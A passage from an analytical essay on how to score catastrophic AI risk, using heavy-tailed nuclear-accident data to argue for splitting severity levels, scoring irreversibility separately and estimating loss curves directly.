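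Some lives might be worse than death. If a year in good health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0, a year of constant torment could be worth −1. The deaths of 8 billion people with 40 healthy years left would lose 320 billion healthy years. Forty years of torment for the same people would lose the equivalent of 640 billion, because they would lose the good years and also suffer the bad ones. A scale with extinction at the top has no level for this outcome. People who think that any life is better than none would reject the −1, but they would need to defend that view even for the worst conditions anyone could impose.

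### When the rarest events set the average

Losses are "heavy-tailed" when very large ones are rare but not nearly rare enough to ignore. Wheatley and colleagues found that the costs of nuclear accidents since 1980 fit a pattern of this kind, the Pareto distribution:

P(cost > *x*) = (*x* ÷ *u*)^−α,

where *u* is the smallest cost covered, $20 million, and α is about 0.55. An accident more than ten times as costly is then only about 3.5 times as rare. Each tenfold range of costs therefore contributes about 2.8 times as much to the average as the range below it. Whenever α is below 1, the contributions keep growing, so the average is infinite unless something limits the largest possible loss.

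One event can outweigh all the others combined. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of the 174 nuclear accidents. Wheatley and colleagues estimated an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident could be worse than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the worst could be ten times as costly. Past accidents can't settle which limit is right, because none has come near the higher one.

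The same thing could easily happen with AI. In the invented example below, a disaster ten times as deadly is four times as rare.

| Deaths | Chance per decade | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 40 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 160 | 625 |
| 1 million | 1 in 640 | About 1,600 |
| 10 million | 1 in 2,560 | About 3,900 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,240 | About 9,800 |
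| 1 billion | 1 in 40,960 | About 24,400 |

The total is about 40,600 expected deaths per decade, and the rarest disaster accounts for 60% of them. A century of records would typically contain one disaster that killed 1,000 people and nothing larger. An analyst who averaged those records would estimate 100 deaths per decade, about 1/400 of the expected total.

Progress on ordinary accidents can hide the risk of extreme ones. Wheatley and colleagues compared nuclear accidents before and after 1980 and found that the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, while the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. A regulator who tracked only the median would have seen a clear improvement and missed the change in the tail.

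The largest accidents may not follow the same pattern as the others. Smythe found no accidents between magnitudes 5.2 and 7.3, but four above that gap. Wheatley and colleagues call such outliers "dragon kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point one failure sets off another until nobody can control the accident. Four events are very little evidence, and some of their magnitudes are doubtful. But if AI accidents behave the same way, an estimate based on even a perfect database of small incidents would understate the chance of a huge one.

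### Adding more levels

The simplest fix is to divide the top level. For example, an expert who gave a 10% chance of level 5 on the MIT scale would have to spread that 10% over five narrower levels.

| Deaths | Chance | Expected deaths, lowest | Expected deaths, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million | 9% | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 0.8% | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.15% | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
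| More than 1 billion, with survivors | 0.04% | 400,000 | 3.2 million |
| Everyone | 0.01% | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Total | 10% | 1.5 million | 7.2 million |

The highest possible total is now less than five times the lowest, down from 8,000 times. Extinction has its own level, so readers who agree with Parfit can give it as much weight as they like.

The drawback is that the answer depends on very small probabilities. If the expert had put extinction at 0.1% instead of 0.01% and taken the difference from the mildest level, the lowest total would rise from 1.5 million to 8.7 million. Few people can tell those two probabilities apart. Coleman and colleagues warn that the public's estimates of extinction may depend heavily on how the question is worded, and experts could have the same problem. With the single level, however, each reader still has to guess these probabilities, without knowing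 what the expert thought.

Adding levels also does not help score harms that involve no deaths. A designer could add anchors for tyranny at each new level, but would have to decide whether a permanent dictatorship ranks above or below the deaths of a billion people.

### Scoring irreversibility separately

Another fix is to keep the existing levels and add a score for recovery. It could run from 0 (society recovers within ten years) through 1 (within a lifetime) and 2 (within centuries) to 3 (never). The score has to measure society's recovery, since every individual death is irreversible.

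| Outcome | HSL level | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 600 million people and society recovers in 40 years | 6 | 1 |
| A war kills 99% of people and the survivors rebuild over 500 years | 6 | 2 |
| Extinction | 6 | 3 |
| A dictatorship takes over without violence and never ends | Very low | 3 |

This separates Parfit's outcomes without anyone having to count future lives, and it flags the bloodless dictatorship, which barely registers on the HSL. It works best as a warning. An official who sorted cases by severity alone would put the dictatorship near the bottom of the list, but would find it by also reviewing every case with a score of 3.

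Assessors would need to keep the two numbers apart, since adding them would rank the dictatorship below the pandemic and multiplying them would repeat the errors of risk matrices. The permanence score makes sense only beside a description of the harm, since permanent changes can be good, as the eradication of smallpox was. It also doesn't distinguish extinction from endless torment, because both score 3.

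In practice, nobody can observe that a dictatorship will never end, and many regimes that expected to last forever have collapsed. An assessor could instead estimate the chance that a dictatorship would last longer than a given period, for example a 5% chance of lasting more than 500 years. This would be a guess, but later experience with surveillance and AI-run police forces could improve it.

### Estimating the tail directly

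An analyst could also drop the top level and estimate a curve that shows, for every death toll *d*, the probability that a disaster kills at least that many people. Expected deaths follow from the curve:

E[deaths] = P(at least 1) + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + …,

with the sum ending at the world's population.

Such a curve can be uncertain even when it is fitted to real accidents, as the nuclear record shows. In Wheatley and colleagues' model, the yearly cost with a 1% chance of being exceeded ranges from about $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the accident rate and on whether the dragon kings are modeled with a separate tail. AI has no comparable record of large disasters, so the upper part of its curve would rest on judgment.

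Building the curve from scenarios doesn't require an incident record, but it can miss risks. According to Wheatley and colleagues, studies of actual accidents have almost always found that probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear plants greatly underestimated the risk. Specialists in the method reply that many assessments cover only normal operation and faults inside the plant, so they were never estimates of the total risk. Either way, a list of AI scenarios leaves out the ones that nobody thought of or was asked to consider. Scenarios and incident records fail in different ways, so an analyst who uses both can at least see how much the two estimates differ.

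A single average from the curve can also hide the disagreement about future generations. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it counts as 10 million expected deaths and would outweigh almost anything else in the assessment. Some people accept that conclusion, while others think policy should not depend on a probability so small and poorly known. An analyst can accommodate both views by reporting the probability of extinction separately from the expected deaths in disasters with survivors. Permanent loss of control and lasting tyranny also need separate entries, each with a probability, the number of people affected and a range for how long it might last.
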